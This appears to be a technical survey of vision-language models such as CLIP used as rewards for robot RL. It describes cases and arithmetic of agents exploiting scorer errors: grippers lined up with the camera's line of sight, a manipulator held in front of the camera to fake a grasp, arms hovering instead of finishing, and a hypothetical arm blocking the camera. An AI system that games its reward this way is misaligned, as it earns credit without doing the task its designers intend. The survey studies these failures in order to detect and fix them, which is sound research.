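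In a simple camera model, a point X meters to the side of the camera's axis and Z meters in front of the camera appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the center of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. An object W meters wide appears f · W / Z pixels wide.

If a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and the target is 1.5 meters straight ahead, a gripper 10 centimeters to the side of the target appears 33 pixels away from it (500 × 0.1 / 1.5). A gripper 10 centimeters behind the target, on the camera's line of sight, appears in the same place as the target. The only difference is that it looks about 6% smaller than it would at the target's distance (1.5/1.6 of the size). The image of a gripper 9 centimeters wide would shrink from 30 pixels to 28.

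With this camera, a 5-centimeter miss to the side moves the gripper's image by 17 pixels. The same miss in depth narrows the image by one pixel. Five centimeters is about the largest miss that still counts as a success in FetchReach. CLIP's usual input is 224 pixels across, so shrinking a 480-pixel picture to fit would roughly halve both pixel changes.

Pictures contain other clues to depth, such as shadows and near objects covering far ones, but covering shows only which object is nearer. A gripper hides a small target behind it whether the gap between them is 10 centimeters or 50.

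A second camera at right angles to the first turns the depth error into a sideways error, so the 10-centimeter miss shows up as 33 pixels again. If the second camera is at 45° instead, the miss shows up as about 23 pixels. Every position along one camera's line of sight to the target looks roughly right from that camera, but the two cameras' lines of sight cross only at the target.

### A gripper lined up with the target

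In a 2025 course project at Stanford, three students trained a FetchReach arm to move its gripper to a red sphere, and the agent ended up exploiting this gap. The scorer was Gemma-3, a general-purpose language model that accepts images and writes out a number. The students never tested CLIP on this task.

In a test before any training, Gemma-3's rewards had a correlation of 0.6 with the true closeness of gripper and target when the two lay in a plane parallel to the screen. The correlation was −0.2 when they lay on a line pointing out of the camera, and 0.1 for random positions.

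They then trained an agent on these rewards and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target, but only 7% of episodes succeeded. (One passage of their write-up says 0%, but the results and the conclusion both say 7%.)

The grippers spread out along the corridor instead of gathering at the target, which is evidence of a camera trick. Finishing inside the corridor wouldn't prove anything by itself, because an agent that reached every target would also finish there. Errors in depth may not explain every miss, though. The students give the corridor a standard deviation of 0.08, apparently in meters. If that describes its width, many grippers were also more than 5 centimeters off to the side.

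The agent exploited its reward, which the students blame on Gemma-3's poor depth perception. Their prompt may be as much at fault, because it asked for the "negative distance in pixels" between the gripper and the sphere. A scorer with perfect vision that followed this instruction would give the maximum score to every gripper position on the camera's line of sight to the sphere. The prompt also told the model that if it couldn't find the sphere, the gripper must be hiding it and was therefore probably close.

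To fix this, the students used a front camera in half of their parallel simulations and a side camera in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of episodes ended within 12 centimeters of the target, so the remaining failures look more like imprecision than a trick. The size of the improvement is uncertain because training took more than 30 hours, which limited the students to a few runs.

They expect CLIP to have the same weakness but say this needs testing. Their own results with CLIP give one reason for doubt. They tried it on three tasks that don't involve depth. An agent rewarded by CLIP learned to balance the pole in CartPole, but agents never succeeded in a small grid maze or a taxi game. In the maze, CLIP gave the goal its highest score, but the other squares all scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, and the agent moved around at random. An arm trained with equally indistinct scores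 might never find the line of sight to exploit.

### The same illusion with human judges

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier case in which people judged the behavior. They watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and the agent trained on a reward function fitted to their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the clips.

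The clips in this case lacked information the judges needed to judge depth. Weak vision is a poor explanation, since people usually judge depth well. A better image model would have the same problem with the same pictures, at least where the remaining clues are faint.

OpenAI kept the same camera but added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth. It is unclear whether such lines would help CLIP. It would have to connect the gripper's position relative to the lines with the words of the task, and nothing in its training specifically rewards that.

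### CLIP's best positions, viewed from the side

The closest evidence for CLIP-style scorers comes from a search through body positions, not from a trained agent. Cachet and colleagues built a set of 2.5 million positions of a humanoid and a blue cube. For each of their 256 descriptions, they picked the position with the highest score from the front. They also picked the position with the highest average over three cameras, one in front and one 45° to each side. They then scored both choices from several directions:

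| Position chosen using | Front | 22.5° left | 45° left | 45° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| Three cameras | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.612 |

The positions chosen for their front-view scores scored more than 0.04 lower when viewed from 45° to either side. By comparison, using this more varied set of positions instead of one from random movement had raised the best front-view score by only 0.013. Some drop is expected, because picking the highest of 2.5 million scores favors positions that happen to suit that camera and that model. But four other CLIP-style models that weren't used to choose the positions also scored them lower from the side.

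In one position chosen for a yoga pose, the humanoid's right leg was out of place, but its body hid the leg from the front camera. For "holding a blue box", the humanoid and the cube appeared close together from the front, but the side views showed a wide gap between them. Two other positions, for a boxing guard and a different yoga pose, looked right from the front but were unstable.

An agent couldn't use all of these errors, because it would fall out of an unstable position, which would lower its reward. A hidden leg or a cube at the wrong distance is a more serious risk, since an agent could hold either arrangement for a whole episode. The experiment shows that such high-scoring positions exist, but not whether an agent would find them during training.

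### One state, several scores

*Viewpoint bias* is a change in score caused by the camera's position rather than the agent's behavior. The cleanest way to measure it is to freeze a simulated state, render it from several cameras, and compare the scores.

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether a CLIP-based safety score fell shortly before a collision. The score compares a picture with four captions describing safe driving and four describing danger, and other researchers have used similar scores to train agents. Tetteh and Fleming recorded episodes from agents that never received the score, so the agents' behavior could not be a response to it.

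Whether the score fell depended on the camera. In a racing simulation, it fell by 0.45 standard deviations in the view from the car itself, but did not clearly fall in the views from behind the car or from above. In PointGoal1, a simple navigation task, it fell in both overhead views but not in the robot's own view. In CarButton1, it fell in three of the four camera views. After the racing result, Tetteh and Fleming predicted the same pattern for the other two environments, but it appeared in neither.

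Someone who chooses a camera by intuition could therefore end up with one that provides almost no useful signal. When Tetteh and Fleming negated the four safe captions, the score still fell before collisions by nearly the same amount. They conclude that the score mostly measures how much a picture resembles a car on a racetrack. It may fall when the car turns away from the track, before any hazard is near.

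In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained a Fetch arm to pick up a red cube using a CLIP-style model and six cameras. Images taken at the same moment received substantially different scores, partly because the gripper can hide the cube from some cameras. The researchers used the mean of the six scores as the reward and found that it varied more smoothly over an episode than the score from one camera.

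Averaging the reward across cameras makes it smoother, but this is weak evidence that the reward is harder to exploit, because averaging smooths almost any set of noisy numbers. Two of the six cameras are also only 3° apart around the table. The full method grasped the cube in about 98% of test episodes, but Ateş and colleagues report no run of it with a single camera, so the success can't be credited to the extra views. Their agent also received a bonus of 1 for a real grasp, which could have contributed to the success.

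Averaging scores across cameras also lets a very good view make up for a bad one. Suppose the correct position scores 0.27 from both the front and the side, while a wrong one scores 0.33 from the front and 0.23 from the side. The wrong position wins on average, 0.28 to 0.27. GROVE's five-view average has this weakness, and so does MVR's random choice of one of four cameras for each episode, because over many episodes the agent still maximizes an average. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would favor the correct position, 0.27 to 0.23, but it would also let one blocked camera ruin the score of a good state.

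### Training CLIP to ignore the camera

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP itself instead of adding cameras to the reward. They took pictures of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and plotted CLIP's image vectors in two dimensions, using a technique that keeps similar vectors close together. The vectors grouped by viewpoint rather than by task, and pictures of a door and a drawer from the same angle had more similar vectors than two pictures of the same door from different angles.

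This clearly illustrates viewpoint bias, but it doesn't show that an agent could exploit it. A fixed camera affects the vector in roughly the same way in every frame, so it favors no action over another. The grouping matters more when the camera changes during training, or when it is mounted on the robot and the agent can steer it.

MARVL's remedy has three parts, the first of which is to fine-tune CLIP on 500 pictures of Meta-World scenes from random viewpoints. One copy of CLIP's image encoder learns to encode the scene, and another learns to encode the viewpoint. A third network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct a picture from the two codes.

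The training works by swapping codes. To redraw scene A from camera 1, the decoder receives the scene code from a picture of A taken by camera 2, and the viewpoint code from a picture of scene B taken by camera 1. It can succeed only if the first code describes the scene regardless of the camera and the second describes the camera regardless of the scene. A further term in the training objective directly penalizes differences between scene codes of the same scene:

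1 − cos(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the codes from two cameras. Another term keeps the scene codes close to the matching text, since otherwise they would be useless for scoring sentences. After about two hours of training, the researchers discard the viewpoint encoder and use the scene encoder as the scorer.

The second part splits each task into stages and uses a start picture and a goal picture for each. If e is the vector of the current picture, e₀ that of the start and d the difference between goal and start, MARVL separates the change since the start into a part along d and a remainder:

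e − e₀ = c · d + n

The method keeps c · d, the component along d, and multiplies the remainder, n, by 1 − α. It applies the idea behind goal-baseline regularization to pictures as well as text. Zhou and colleagues treat n as noise, which is reasonable for flickering backgrounds. But the method wouldn't catch a gripper that only lines up with its target from the camera's view, because that picture closely resembles the goal picture, mostly along d.

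The third part passes the score through a steep curve that pushes low values toward zero, with a threshold set from the scores in the first 10,000 steps. This stops an agent from getting small rewards for irrelevant movements.

### How well MARVL worked

Zhou and colleagues tested MARVL on eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds each. Every agent also received the true reward for success. The paper has no table of success rates, but its learning curves show that MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than FuRL and other methods based on image–text scores. MARVL matched an agent trained on Meta-World's hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed it at pushing an object and opening a door.

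Several experiments bear on the camera more directly:

- With the original CLIP encoder in place of the fine-tuned one, performance fell on Meta-World. It fell severely on a different simulated arm, which neither encoder had been tuned for.
- When the researchers switched cameras every five steps during a successful episode, the original CLIP score jumped up and down. The fine-tuned score stayed consistent and followed the progress of the task.
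- Agents trained under three different camera positions all reached high success rates on pressing a button and opening a drawer.

The camera-switching result is the strongest of these because the actions were identical and only the encoder differed. The last result is harder to interpret because there is no comparison with agents trained on the original CLIP under the same three cameras. Those agents might also have succeeded, especially with help from the true reward.

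None of the experiments tests the case in the projection example, where a gripper hovers behind or in front of its target. Fine-tuning can't recover information about distance that a picture doesn't contain. It could teach the encoder to rely more on small clues such as size and shadow, because pictures from other cameras reveal the difference, but 500 pictures seem too few to teach this reliably. MARVL also needs goal pictures for each stage. The researchers collected them by hand for the main experiments, though they also had some success with pictures from an image generator. Either way, the method is less simple than describing a task in one sentence.

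### Has a CLIP-rewarded agent used a camera trick?

No published experiment appears to document a CLIP-rewarded agent turning toward its camera, approaching it or blocking its view to raise the score. This behavior has been predicted for CLIP but shown only with two other scorers, Gemma-3 and a reward function learned from human choices. Schroeder and colleagues add that agents rewarded by GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which also aren't CLIP models, quickly learn to exploit errors in perception. They link these errors partly to scenes the camera shows incompletely.

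The absence of reports may be due more to the experiments than to CLIP, since the camera set-up determines which tricks are possible. Cachet and colleagues used cameras that follow the humanoid from 2.65 meters away, so it can't make itself look larger by walking toward them. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed their camera in place, so an agent could in principle approach it, but a 1.5-second episode leaves little time to walk. Turning to face the camera is easier, and it could increase the reward if frontal views score higher. A rater who checks only the pose would still count the episode as a success.

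Researchers could look for such tricks with little effort by scoring trained agents' final states from a camera not used in training. If a robot arm's final state scored high from the training camera but much lower from the new one, and the gripper was far from its target, that would be good evidence of a camera trick. Researchers would need to compare the new camera's score with its scores for correct states, because CLIP may score even a perfect grasp lower from some directions.

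## Robot arms that score well without finishing the task

Success at a manipulation task often depends on a small part of the image, such as whether a drawer has slid out a few centimeters or a gripper has closed around a cup rather than stopping beside it. CLIP scores the whole image, and a table, a robot arm and a closed drawer may already match "open a drawer" fairly well, so an arm can earn most of the available reward without touching anything.

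### How little of the picture changes

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which an arm pushes a peg into a hole. The peg is about 2 centimeters in size, or about 7 pixels in CLIP's 224-by-224-pixel input. The CLIP model used, ViT-B/32, first divides the image into 49 square patches, each 32 pixels wide, and the peg fits inside one. Inserting the peg therefore changes very little of the model's input, whereas swinging the arm across the table changes many patches.

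For vectors of length 1, going from an untouched scene with vector v to a finished one with vector v′ changes the score by

t · (v′ − v)

Finishing the task raises the score substantially only if it moves the image's vector a long way in the direction of the sentence's vector t. If a closed drawer scores 0.27 and an open one 0.28, an arm that never touches the drawer gets 96% of the reward per step that it would get with the drawer open. The arm could still learn from the 0.01 difference if nothing else affected the score. But if a certain arm position adds 0.02 whatever the drawer does, reaching that position increases the reward more than opening the drawer.

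### When it pays to wait

The rule for ending an episode can make this worse. Suppose an arm hovers beside a cup it should lift, and every image scores 0.28. If the episode lasts 500 steps, hovering earns a total reward of 140. If lifting the cup at step 100 ends the episode, the arm earns only 28, plus any success bonus.

In general, let c be the score per step, T the length of the episode, n the step at which the arm could finish, and B the bonus. Without discounting, waiting pays when

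c(T − n) > B

Here the left side is 0.28 × 400 = 112, so a typical bonus of 1 is far too small. Discounting lowers the threshold but doesn't remove the problem, since at step 100 the remaining 400 steps of hovering are still worth about 27.5 with γ = 0.99 and 5.6 with γ = 0.95.

If success doesn't end the episode, the arm should finish the task whenever the image of the finished task scores even slightly higher than the image of the arm hovering. If finishing raises the score from 0.28 to 0.29, the arm gains 4 points over the remaining 400 steps. Waiting earns more only if finishing lowers the score, for example because the gripper now covers the cup. A penalty of 1 for every unfinished step also removes the incentive to wait, because hovering then earns −0.72 per step.

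No published experiment appears to show a CLIP-rewarded arm putting off success to keep collecting reward, so this behavior is still an inference. But researchers have documented arms that stop near their target, and scores that are as high before success as after it.

### Is the picture at fault, or the sentence?

Small changes in the picture can't be the whole explanation. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022; a different group from AnySkill's) tested untuned CLIP on recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The arm tried to open doors and a microwave and to turn burner knobs, and some attempts failed. The researchers ranked the recorded frames by how well they matched a goal, then counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed.

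Their method, ZeST, compares changes instead of whole pictures:

cos(v − v₀, g − g₀)

Here v₀ is the vector of the episode's first picture, g that of the goal, and g₀ that of a description or picture of the starting condition. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever stays the same, such as the kitchen itself. The goal could be a sentence or a picture:

| How CLIP received the goal | Correct frames in the top 25 |
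|---|---|
| Pictures from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| A sentence | 9.8% |
| (Random choice) | 11.4% |

Every row used the same image encoder on the same frames, so the encoder's vectors must have contained a good deal of information about whether the task was done. Pictures from the same kitchen identified the two turned burner knobs in 98% and 100% of cases, though the position of the arm may have helped. Sentences scored 0% for both knobs and did much better than chance only for one door (46%, against 5% for random choice). So at least in this kitchen, the main problem was that the sentence's vector didn't point toward the relevant change.

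Cui and colleagues also used their score as the reward for learning from recorded attempts. The resulting policies reached 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for policies that copied the recordings. But the goals in that experiment were internet pictures, so it doesn't show that an arm can learn from a goal written as a sentence. The researchers also say that their method needs an obvious visual change, and that it often works only after someone removes the arm from the picture, because the arm blocks the view.

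In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained agents using only sentences to specify the goals. Their basic reward was only the dot product of CLIP's image and sentence vectors, without fine-tuning. With this reward, agents learned to balance a double pendulum but failed at three robot-arm tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking one block on another, and placing one block to the right of another. The researchers don't describe what the arms did instead.

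In a series of pictures in which a blue object gets closer to a yellow one, the score for a sentence describing the two objects as close together rose as the gap shrank, then dipped at the closest picture. An arm that maximized this score would stop short of the closest position. It might still have succeeded, since the task only required the distance to fall below a threshold, but untuned CLIP gave a less complete state a higher score.

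Mahmoudieh and colleagues then used CLIP in a different way:

1. They used CLIP to find where each named object was in a picture, by tracing which pixels most affected the match with the object's name.
2. They wrote captions from the coordinates. If the first object was further left in the picture, for example, the caption placed it "on the left of" the second.
3. They trained a CLIP-style model on these pictures and captions.
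4. They gave the agent a reward of 1 when the goal sentence matched the picture better than a set of wrong sentences did, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, arms did as well on all three tasks as arms rewarded from the objects' true positions. The arms could evidently do the tasks, so the problem was the original score. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the new training and the all-or-nothing reward.

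### Subtracting the starting picture

A score based on changes should reduce the incentive to hover, because a scene that looks as it did at the start no longer earns anything. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version for robot arms in a method called LAMP. They used untuned CLIP (ViT-B/32) and the reward

r = (v − v₀) · (t − t₀)

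where t comes from the instruction, such as "open microwave", and t₀ from its opposite, "close microwave". Multiplying this out gives

r = (v · t − v · t₀) − (v₀ · t − v₀ · t₀)

The second bracket is constant within an episode, so the reward measures how much better the image matches the instruction than its opposite, compared with the start of the episode. Anything that matches both equally, such as the presence of a microwave, cancels out.

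The subtraction gives the first picture a score of exactly 0 instead of about 0.27, so an arm that does nothing for 500 steps gets no reward. But the subtraction doesn't make a small movement of the door count for more than a large movement of the arm. The cosine in ZeST adds another risk because it ignores how far the picture's vector has moved. A barely visible change can score as high as a fully open door if it moves the vector in the same direction.

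Adeniji and colleagues plotted the ZeST score over expert episodes and found that it was very noisy and did not rise smoothly toward success. Two scorers trained on video had the same problem. The researchers concluded that training an arm to maximize such scores was unlikely to produce stable solutions, and used the scores only for pretraining, in which the arm practices before learning its real task. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations made up nine-tenths of the weight in the pretraining reward. The arm then learned the task itself from a hand-written reward based on the simulator's state.

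The researchers tried the CLIP version on one task, picking up a cup, and report that it did reasonably well. This shows only that the score can be useful for pretraining, and even that benefit may depend little on what the sentence means. The researchers also replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare, using their main scorer, R3M, which learned from video. Arms pretrained on Shakespeare later learned to pick up the cup about as well as arms pretrained on sensible instructions when there was no bonus for unfamiliar situations, but clearly less well when there was one.

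### Making the arm invisible

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested untuned CLIP under more favorable conditions, as a baseline for their own method. In their three Meta-World tasks, they started the gripper close to the object, moved the camera so that the object was near the center, and made the robot transparent in the images. Their text prompts described finished states, such as "The drawer is opened." CLIP's similarity score was the only reward.

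The CLIP-rewarded agents solved only the easiest of the seven tasks, CartPole. They struggled with all six manipulation tasks:

- opening a drawer
- pushing a soccer ball into a goal
- sweeping a cube into a hole
- folding a cloth
- straightening a rope
- moving a glass of water without spilling it

The results are averages over five seeds, which the researchers plot as learning curves without listing final success rates.

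In the three Meta-World failures, the agents can't have been earning extra reward by hovering near the object, because the arm was transparent and the picture was the same whether it was beside the drawer handle or somewhere else. This also meant the score couldn't guide the arm to the handle, which is presumably why the researchers started the gripper nearby. Once the object moved, the score may have been too irregular to learn from. Wang and colleagues found CLIP's scores generally noisy even when an expert completed these tasks.

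The pictures contained enough information to learn a better reward than CLIP's. The researchers' own method, like Müller and Kudenko's, trains a network on a vision-language model's comparisons of pictures (Gemini-Pro, or GPT-4V for the cloth), but it uses the network's output directly as the reward. With the same learning-algorithm settings, this reward beat CLIP on all seven tasks and, on six of them, did at least as well as a reward learned from perfectly accurate comparisons.

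For the water task, the researchers report that the baseline agents either left the glass where it was or spilled a lot of water. They don't say which baseline did which, so neither behavior can be attributed to CLIP.

### Arms that stop near the goal

The closest documented cases to the hovering example come from Fu and colleagues, whose robot arm got stuck in a corner instead of opening a door. Their plot of the gripper's path shows that the corner was where the gripper would be after successfully opening the door, but the arm never touched the handle. When the task was to close a window, the arm moved close to it but again never touched the handle.

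The door result looks like exploitation. The arm moved to where it would be in a picture of the finished task, which is a conspicuous part of that picture, but didn't get the door into its final position. However, the scorer was LIV, not CLIP. It is also unclear what reward the arm received, because the main text describes similarity alone, while the plot's caption adds a reward for success.

Hovering could have earned the most reward if the arm received only the similarity reward, but not if it also received the success reward. The researchers subtracted 1 from the success reward, so the arm got −1 for each unfinished step and 0 for each finished one. They multiplied the similarity, a cosine between −1 and 1, by 0.05, so an unfinished step earned at most −0.95 in total and a finished step earned at least −0.05. An arm that hovers under this combined reward has therefore failed to find the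 better behavior.

The researchers compared several rewards on ten Meta-World tasks, with five seeds each. "Similarity alone" is the VLM-RM method, apparently with LIV as the scorer.

| Task | Success reward alone | Similarity alone | Success + LIV | Success + CLIP | FuRL with LIV | FuRL with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Open door | 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
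| Close drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Insert peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push puck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Reach | 60% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close window | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 80% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 37% | 0% | 28% | 38% | 76% | 70% |

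(The 50% for opening the door is odd. Each of the five runs counts as either a success or a failure, so only multiples of 20% should be possible.)

Arms rewarded only for similarity scored 0% on all ten tasks, even closing a drawer, which every arm with a success reward learned to do. They therefore probably didn't fail at the drawer task because they couldn't find the solution during training. With goal-baseline regularization, they still scored 0% on all ten tasks.

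Adding untuned CLIP to the success reward made almost no difference on average, and an image score similarly gave only a small gain in MVR's Meta-World experiments. Adding LIV made results worse. On the door task, arms with CLIP succeeded in 60% of runs and arms with LIV in none, so the behavior in the corner isn't evidence about CLIP.

### How FuRL gets arms unstuck

FuRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, leaves the scorer's own weights unchanged and adds two things. The first, *reward alignment*, passes the picture vector and the sentence vector through small networks trained on the arm's own experience. Whenever a frame o⁻ from a failed episode scores too close to a frame o⁺ from a successful one, or above it, training incurs a loss of

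max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + 0.1)

so the successful frame has to win by at least 0.1. A similar loss makes later frames of a successful episode score higher than earlier ones. Before the arm has succeeded even once, the method ranks frames by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

The other addition, *relay*, helps the arm reach its first success. A second agent, trained only on the success reward, takes turns controlling the arm within each episode. When the first agent gets stuck in a high-scoring position, the second can move the arm somewhere else. Both agents learn from the shared recordings.

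The researchers also tested relay without reward alignment. The average success rate rose from 28% to 54%, with increases from 0% to 80% on the door task and from 0% to 60% on the button task. The first agent's reward was still the success reward plus the unmodified LIV score. Since better exploration was enough to produce success in most runs, the original arms had probably failed to find the behavior with the highest reward, as the arithmetic above implies. An inaccurate score can thus keep an arm from finishing a task even when finishing would bring much more reward.

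Alignment raised the average further, from 54% to 76%. To show why the original score needed correcting, the researchers compared 50 expert episodes with 50 from a partly trained arm that never succeeded. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and some unfinished states scored as high as the expert's finished state or higher. These are false positives, though the scores again apparently came from LIV.

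Neither version of FuRL learned to insert a peg or to pick up and place an object. In both tasks, the arm must grasp an object before moving it to the goal, so a first success is unlikely to happen by chance. Without one, reward alignment can learn only from failed attempts and the goal image.

### Rewarding any departure from the start

The most recent of these methods, Reward-Zero, again uses untuned CLIP, but adds its score to a hand-written task reward instead of replacing it. Zhang and colleagues define the score as

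Φ = 0.7 · cos(picture, goal sentence) − 0.3 · cos(picture, starting picture)

The second term penalizes a picture for resembling the start. This should discourage an arm from waiting beside an untouched object, but it also rewards visual changes that have nothing to do with the task. Two pictures of the same scene usually have a similarity close to 1, and an arm blocking the camera could lower it substantially. A made-up example shows the risk:

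| State | Match with goal sentence | Match with start | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.125 |
| Drawer open | 0.27 | 0.95 | −0.096 |
| Arm in front of the camera, drawer closed | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.080 |

The arm in front of the camera scores highest, even though it has done nothing to the drawer. Nobody has reported an agent doing this with Reward-Zero.

Before training any agents, the researchers tested the score on frames from six successful episodes, taken when the task was 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% complete. The score rose between consecutive frames in 13 of 18 cases. It rose every time in only two episodes, but the last frame scored higher than the first in all six.

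The last of these results is less impressive than it looks because the first frame matches itself perfectly and so always gets the largest possible penalty. This gives almost any later frame an advantage over it, including the one reached by the first step of each episode. If the score rose on all six first steps, it rose on only seven of the other twelve, which is close to chance. The researchers don't report a test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the goal description, which would show how much the result depends on that description.

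The score rose more clearly when the picture changed a lot, as when a drawer opened or a four-legged robot walked to a target. Inserting a peg and stacking cubes changed the score much less, as expected from the argument about small objects.

For training, the researchers add a bonus for being near completion:

β · σ(10(Φ − 0.7)) · (1 + ΔΦ)

where σ is the logistic function, β a weight and ΔΦ any rise in the score since the previous measurement. With CLIP scores, this bonus should be almost zero. If a picture's similarity to a sentence rarely exceeds 0.4, then Φ rarely exceeds 0.28 even without the penalty, and σ is only about 0.015 at that point. At the values in the table above, it is below 0.001. The setting of 0.7 would make more sense for a different version of the method, which compares the goal sentence with a written description of the scene. Unless the researchers rescaled the CLIP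 scores, which they don't mention, most of the effect must have come from the rest of the added reward.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as one for both manipulation and walking, but the only training result they link to a named task is for the four-legged robot, which reached its target more often with the added score than with the hand-written reward alone. Reward-Zero therefore provides evidence about how CLIP scores pictures of manipulation, but not about what an arm does when it trains on those scores.

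### Training the scorer on robot videos

The strongest results for manipulation come from scorers trained on examples of robots succeeding and failing. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's encoders on captioned videos. Like Fu and colleagues, they added the resulting score to a reward for success.

They changed CLIP in two ways that bear directly on unfinished tasks. First, they added a training loss that penalizes the model whenever its score falls from one moment of a successful video to the next, so it learns to give higher scores as the task progresses. Second, they stopped using cosine similarity because they found that encoding the video and the sentence separately and then comparing the two vectors lost too much information about whether the task was complete. Their model instead processes the sentence together with the sequence of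 frames and outputs a score directly.

On 13 hard Meta-World tasks, arms with this score succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the success reward alone. The scorer had trained on 40 successful videos of each task and on 1,600 failures. When it trained on recordings of other robots instead, success rose only from 62% to 72%. On four hard tasks that Alakuijala and colleagues had left out of the training videos, arms succeeded 79% of the time with the score and 42% without it. Much of the benefit therefore carried over to new tasks, at least in the same simulated setting.

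Newer general-purpose models still confuse unfinished tasks with finished ones. *RoboReward* gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which a real robot failed to grasp a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but only 2 when the robot opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the video ended with the monkey still in the air above the towel.

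That last error is a real-life version of the hovering example, but the scorer isn't CLIP, and the example doesn't show whether a robot would learn to exploit the error. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scorers trained specifically on robot videos can also reward a completed action on the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer.

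## How scorer reward compared with real success

When a scorer rewards an arm for opening the wrong drawer, reward can rise throughout training whether or not the arm learns the task. Researchers can tell only by also measuring ground-truth success. How much they learn from comparing the two depends on when they measure success, which tasks they use, and whether they record what failed agents did.

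### Agents in a house and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most favorable comparison for CLIP. They trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint, and in AndroidEnv, an emulated Android phone. In Playhouse, the agents had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another object. On the phone, they had to open a named app, chosen from ten common apps or from a larger set with fifty more.

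Their all-or-nothing reward requires the goal's probability, p, to pass a threshold. If c is the similarity for the goal sentence, cⱼ the similarity for each goal on the fixed list (including the right one) and τ a setting called the temperature, then

p = exp(c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Suppose a picture of an open calculator app scores 0.28 for "calculator" and 0.25 for each of three other apps. With τ = 0.01, p is 0.87, so a difference of only 0.03 in similarity produces a clear decision. As with LAMP's opposite instructions, anything that raises all the similarities equally cancels out. But comparing the goals helps only with mistakes that resemble one of the other goals. If those all name different objects, an agent standing beside a cup might pass the threshold for "lift the cup" without touching it.

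The agents trained only on the scorer reward, while the researchers logged the true reward from the simulator. The two rose together, with a systematic gap that the researchers attribute to scorer errors. Within their training budget, they saw no reward hacking, by which they mean the true reward falling while the scorer reward keeps rising.

That definition is strict and can miss rewarded failures. If real success rose steadily from 10% to 50% of episodes while false positives rose from 5% to 25%, both curves would keep rising, yet a quarter of episodes would end in a rewarded failure. The gap in the DeepMind plots is also hard to interpret because the scorer reward comes from the training goals and the true reward from held-out ones. Part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unfamiliar goals. The researchers don't describe the failed episodes.

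They also compared CLIP-style models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On a fixed set of Playhouse recordings, larger models had better precision (the share of rewarded states that are real successes) for a given recall (the share of real successes that get the reward). Agents trained with the larger models also earned more true reward. This is better evidence that larger models help than the kneeling experiments, where EPIC distance improved steadily with size but success jumped from 0% to 100% at the largest model.

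In the Android tasks, agents did better when the sentence given to CLIP described a finished state ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") than when it gave a command ("Open [app]"). The researchers suggest this is because captions in CLIP's training data are rarely phrased as commands.

### False positives and missing rewards

CLIP did much worse in three games that require long sequences of steps: Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game with ladders, ropes and keys), a Minigrid task (visiting objects in the right order in a maze of rooms) and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents a written walkthrough and used CLIP to reward progress on the current instruction, in addition to the game's own rare rewards. They first fine-tuned CLIP on recordings from each game, so these results don't describe untuned CLIP.

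The table gives a score that combines the success rates of the individual steps. It isn't comparable between games.

| Training reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| + CLIP on single frames | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| + exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| + corrected CLIP | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| + corrected CLIP and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

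Agents trained with the frame-level CLIP reward did worse in all three games than agents trained on the game reward alone. A version that used several frames did slightly better, but still worse than the game reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received CLIP rewards for falling off cliffs.

Before training, the Crafter scorer had a precision of 0.98 on validation data, which didn't come from the agents later trained on the scorer's reward. An agent that explores reaches many situations missing from that data, and it returns to the ones that earn reward. Crafter is a flawed example, though, because the researchers found that the fixed walkthrough also limited the agents' performance. For instance, it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

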